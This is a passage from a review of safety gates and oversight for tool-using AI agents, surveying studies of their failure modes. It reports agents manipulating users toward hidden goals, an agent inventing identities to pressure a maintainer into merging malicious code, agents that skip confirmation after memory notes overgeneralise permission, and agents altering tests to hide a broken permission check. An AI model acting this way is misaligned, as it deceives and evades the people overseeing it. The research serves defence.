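If a language model reviews an agent's actions, the agent can get an unsafe action approved by trying repeatedly. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, tested reviewers on 500 proposed changes to databases, access rights and other computing infrastructure. A single model approved 18.5 percent of the unsafe changes, while a panel of different models approved 0.3 percent. If those rates applied independently to each new attempt, the chance of at least one approval in ten unsafe attempts would be 87 percent with the single model and 3 percent with the panel. With 50 attempts, the panel's figure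 would rise to 14 percent.

### Certifying a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues fix this by working out a set of permitted actions before considering any proposal, and controlling the probability that the set contains even one bad action. Suppose the sensors on the car from the earlier example put the gap to a stationary lorry between 50 and 58 metres. At 20 metres per second, with a decision every half second, the car needs a gap of at least 50 metres to hold its speed safely. The gate therefore permits steady driving and braking but no acceleration. A bad proposal can pass only if the true gap is under 50 metres. If the probability of that is 5 percent, it stays at 5 percent however many proposals the network makes.

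Let α<sub>*t*</sub> be the largest probability that the set at step *t* contains a bad action, meaning one that would break the safety requirement or leave the fallback unable to keep it. Let η be the probability that the safety case made at design time, including the evidence for the fallback, is wrong. Then

$$P(\text{safety violation}) \le \sum_t \alpha_t + \eta$$

This bound holds for any proposer, even one that knows the true state, sees the permitted set and picks the worst action in it. The system carries out a proposal only if it is in the permitted set, and otherwise uses the fallback. A violation therefore requires either a bad action in the permitted set at some step or a failure of the design-time safety case, and the bound is the sum of the probabilities of these events.

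Wan and colleagues also prove that nothing weaker works for a single step. A worst-case proposer can carry out a bad action exactly as often as the set contains one. Developers can therefore replace the model behind such a gate without redoing the safety argument. A worse model triggers the fallback more often but doesn't raise the bound.

The summed risk bound can still become useless over a long run. At 0.1 percent per step, it reaches 100 percent after 1,000 steps. Wan and colleagues recommend estimating the state with an error bound that covers the whole run at once, then using ordinary deterministic code to compute the permitted set from that estimate. They also warn against checking each measurement separately, because 95 percent intervals for 13 independent measurements are all correct only 51 percent of the time.

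A gate with fixed rules, such as LeanGuard, avoids the retry problem because the rules and the database determine which calls can pass. It still depends on the theorem's no-bypass assumption that the proposer can act only through the gate. The agent's own statements must also be unable to weaken the check. If a rule skipped the check whenever the model reported high confidence, a hostile model could approve its own calls.

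The theorem also covers only one gate. An agent with separate gates for email, files and payments would need a further analysis.

### When safe and unsafe situations look alike

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder, which is harmless if a backup exists and a disaster if it doesn't. Let α be the probability that the gate permits a bad action when there is no backup, and β the probability that it refuses the deletion when there is one. Let δ be the total variation distance between the gate's observations in the two situations, which is 0 if they look identical and 1 if the gate can always tell them apart. Wan and colleagues prove that

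$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

The gate can respond only to what it observes, so its chance of permitting the deletion can differ by at most δ between the two situations. That chance is 1 − β with a backup and at most α without one, which gives 1 − β ≤ α + δ.

If dangerous and harmless deletions look identical to a gate, and it permits at most 1 percent of the dangerous ones, it must refuse at least 99 percent of the harmless ones. If δ is 0.5, it must still refuse at least 49 percent. A more capable reviewer with the same information faces the same limit. He and Yu's safety results exclude ambiguous scenarios, so they do not show how well the panel handles them.

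Designers can avoid the limit by making the dangerous situation impossible, for instance by backing up every folder the agent can reach. The gate can also permit only actions that are safe in both situations, such as moving the folder to a holding area, or hand control to the fallback. Querying a backup service, where possible, raises δ.

Sometimes the gate lacks information about past events. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may export data because its manager gave it permission. The organisation then revokes the manager's permission. The export should stop if the agent's permission depended entirely on the manager, but not if the organisation had also authorised the agent directly. Before the revocation, a list of current permissions looks the same in both cases, so the gate needs a record of who granted each permission to whom.

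Choi and colleagues tested four language models on 16 pairs of such cases, counting a pair only if both answers were correct. With short extracts from the history, the models got at most 2 pairs right. When a trusted system also supplied the correct decision, they got 15 or 16 right. Keeping the record in ordinary software is therefore much safer than relying on the agent's memory.

### Changes between the check and the action

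A decision that was correct when the gate made it can be wrong by the time the action takes effect. An agent might read that a manager has approved a software release, spend ten minutes preparing it, and publish it after the manager has withdrawn the approval. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) gave an early definition of it for language-model agents.

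*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about now-fixed approval failures in three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval remained in force after a relevant change. For example, a user could approve a script, and the product would still run it after someone had rewritten it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments that the user couldn't see. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common such failures are.

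Santos-Grueiro also gave five models 18 tasks and told them to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. After an agent's first preparation or write, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised change when nothing outside the agent prevented it.

| Model | No signal | Agent receives a notice | Agent can query the status |
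|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's filter blocked the other runs. The three strongest models nearly always obeyed a notice that reached them in time. A status tool helped much less unless the model used it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in 34 of 36 runs. Even an obedient agent can't respond to a withdrawal that comes after the last thing it reads.

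The fix is to have the service that makes the change verify the approval and write the change in one indivisible step. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a separate recheck just before the write caught earlier withdrawals of approval but missed those that came between the recheck and the write.

This failure can happen without an attacker. In one test, all five models sent two edits to the same ticket together, both approved for version 7. The first edit created version 8, so the approval no longer covered the second. LangChain, a framework for building agents, applied the second edit in all five runs, while the protected service rejected it every time. The protection can also be too strict. Because approvals applied to a whole version of a ticket, a change to a field the agent had never read caused three or four rejections per model.

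A single indivisible step is harder to arrange when one service holds the approval and another makes the change. Santos-Grueiro's system issues a single-use, short-lived reservation for one exact change. Withdrawing the approval before the reservation expires may be too late to stop the change. The system's extra checks added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

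The check can also have little effect on usefulness. In a test with coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to a live system in all 12 runs in which someone had silently withdrawn approval and no check was in place. With the check, they published none of these releases to the live system, and in 11 of 12 runs they used a separately approved test system instead, as their instructions allowed.

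Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, measured which facts the final check has to cover. The test used 10,302 approved actions. A program changed the circumstances of most of them before the agent carried them out, which made 4,403 invalid.

| What the system checks | Invalid actions carried out | Valid actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, but only when the agent makes the proposal | 100% | 100% |
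| At execution, that the action is the same | 61% | 100% |
| At execution, that the permissions are the same | 39% | 100% |
| At execution, both together | 0% | 100% |

On a test suite from other researchers, however, the full check let through 25 percent of 2,560 attacks. Many of these attacks changed facts that the check didn't record, such as where a piece of data had come from. Santos-Grueiro's computer-checked proofs have the same limit, because they assume that the policy lists every relevant fact and that every change passes through the protected service.

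### Persuading the person who approves

A gate on tool calls usually doesn't check what an agent writes to people, so the agent can ask a person to do something the gate would have refused. If that person also approves the agent's actions, the agent's text can influence the gate itself. This violates Wan and colleagues' condition that nothing the proposer says may weaken the check.

In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions with an AI assistant's help. Some assistants had a hidden goal, such as getting access to the user's entire home directory while helping to build a website. They achieved it 65.4 percent of the time. When a second, weaker model watched the conversation and privately warned the user, that rate fell to 30.4 percent. The warnings also made people more suspicious of honest assistants, whose success rate dropped by 8.6 percentage points.

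The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which an agent with open internet access submitted malicious code to a real software project. The agent then invented several identities to press the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, but the institute says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success.

An agent can also influence the decision when the approver is a model instead of a person. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports that one agent's attempts at persuasion raised another agent's approval rate by about 18 percentage points, and deception raised it by 31 to 36 points.

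One remedy is to show the approver what the action will do, in text the agent can't write. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested such a display and found that it gave no protection when a simulated approver relied on the agent's explanation. The display helped the approver only after the researchers removed the explanation.

People also approve too much when nobody is trying to persuade them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but can run anything the script contains. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software company Unless, cites an Anthropic trial in which human review caught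 13.6 percent of dangerous commands and an automated check caught 89 percent.

Standing rules could reduce the number of prompts, but only if people are willing to commit to them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who decided on every action let through about 40 percent of the excessive ones, compared with about 60 percent for people who could set rules in advance. The rule-setters chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what the agent asked.

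### Lessons stored in memory

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next. Writing a note has no immediate effect on the outside world, so a gate on actions has little reason to refuse it, but the note can change what the agent does much later. Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested whether this can happen when every interaction is harmless. The main experiment had four steps:

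1. An agent carried out one of 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file.
2. The first time it asked for confirmation, a scripted user objected with one of six phrases, such as "you don't need to keep asking me."
3. The agent finished the chore and could write a note to its memory.
4. A new session began with the note loaded and a different task, in which a mistake would be serious.

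These 300 serious scenarios were all simulated. In 200 of them, half about coding and half about everyday life, the agent could discover a reason to ask the user before going ahead. In the other 100, an optional check would have revealed a problem. A model rated the stakes on a ten-point scale, with a median of 2 for the chores and 9 for the later scenarios. The researchers counted an episode as unsafe if the agent took an irreversible action without first asking or checking, whichever the scenario called for.

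Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1 percent of episodes. With the notes in memory, Sonnet acted unsafely in 66 to 81 percent and Opus in 35 to 58 percent, depending on the type of scenario. Although every note came from a coding chore, the effect was about as strong in everyday episodes. When it should have asked the user, Sonnet failed to ask in 79 percent of everyday episodes and 81 percent of coding episodes.

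The agents had turned permission for one chore into a general rule. In one note, an agent wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions." A model rated 93 percent of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. But badly written notes were only part of the problem, because the two models still acted unsafely in 10 to 60 percent of episodes when the researchers loaded the original conversation instead. A note's rated breadth also didn't reliably predict unsafe behaviour, so inspecting the notes would not be a sufficient safeguard.

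Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke failures and tested mostly Claude models, so the percentages don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. But the results show that an agent's good record without memory can be of very little use in predicting how it will behave with memory.

In these experiments, the agent decided whether to ask. A gate that requires a fresh confirmation for every large payment would block an unconfirmed one regardless of what is in the agent's notes. Optional checks are harder to enforce this way because someone has to write each one into the rules beforehand.

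Memory can also lead an agent to damage the evidence that a later check relies on. In another experiment, agents spent ten sessions correctly updating outdated software tests. They then encountered a correct test that failed because a safeguard was broken. In one case, a permission check gave unknown users an administrator's rights. Agents with notes altered the test to hide the fault in 33 of 60 episodes, while agents without memory did so in none of 15 episodes. A gate that admits code whenever its tests pass would admit the faulty code, so agents should not be able to change the tests that the gate uses.

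### Errors in the written policy

A gate can enforce its rules perfectly and still admit harmful actions if the rules are wrong. Suppose a shop wants its agent to refund at most $100 per order without approval, but the written rule limits each refund to $100. The agent can then refund $100 five times on the same order. A proof of correct enforcement, such as LeanGuard's, would not reveal this mistake, because it shows only that the gate follows the written rule.

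Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in writing the policy. Such mistakes are common in at least one simple kind of policy, the denylist, which names forbidden commands and permits everything else. In one study that Rashidi describes, an automated search for ways around 1,709 real denylists succeeded against 69 to 98.6 percent of them, depending on the type of bypass. Omissions are less dangerous in a list of permitted actions, because they usually block something useful rather than permit something dangerous.

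A language model can also make mistakes when it translates written instructions into formal rules. In an example from *VIGIL* (2026), a rule restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translation dropped the word "bulk", so the monitor raised an alarm when an agent harmlessly moved a single event. If a permission to change single events lost the word "single", the agent could rewrite the whole calendar.

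*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes checking that a policy's original text and its formal version lead to the same decision in every situation the system can reach. This is difficult for a rule such as "do not share sensitive data", because what counts as sensitive depends on the context, and formal policy languages can't express that dependence. Even a correct policy needs correct facts, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes its guarantee conditional on accurate information about events, actions and identities.

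*Tether* (2026) describes a way to find some of these errors before the agent runs. Someone writes a short statement of what must never happen, and software tries to prove that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, can lead to it. If the proof fails, the software searches for a sequence that leads to it. For the shop, the statement could be that refunds on one order never total more than $100 without approval, and two unapproved refunds of $100 would be a counterexample. But the software can test only the statements it receives, so if the shop forgets to state the per-order limit, the repeated refunds will pass both the verification and the gate.
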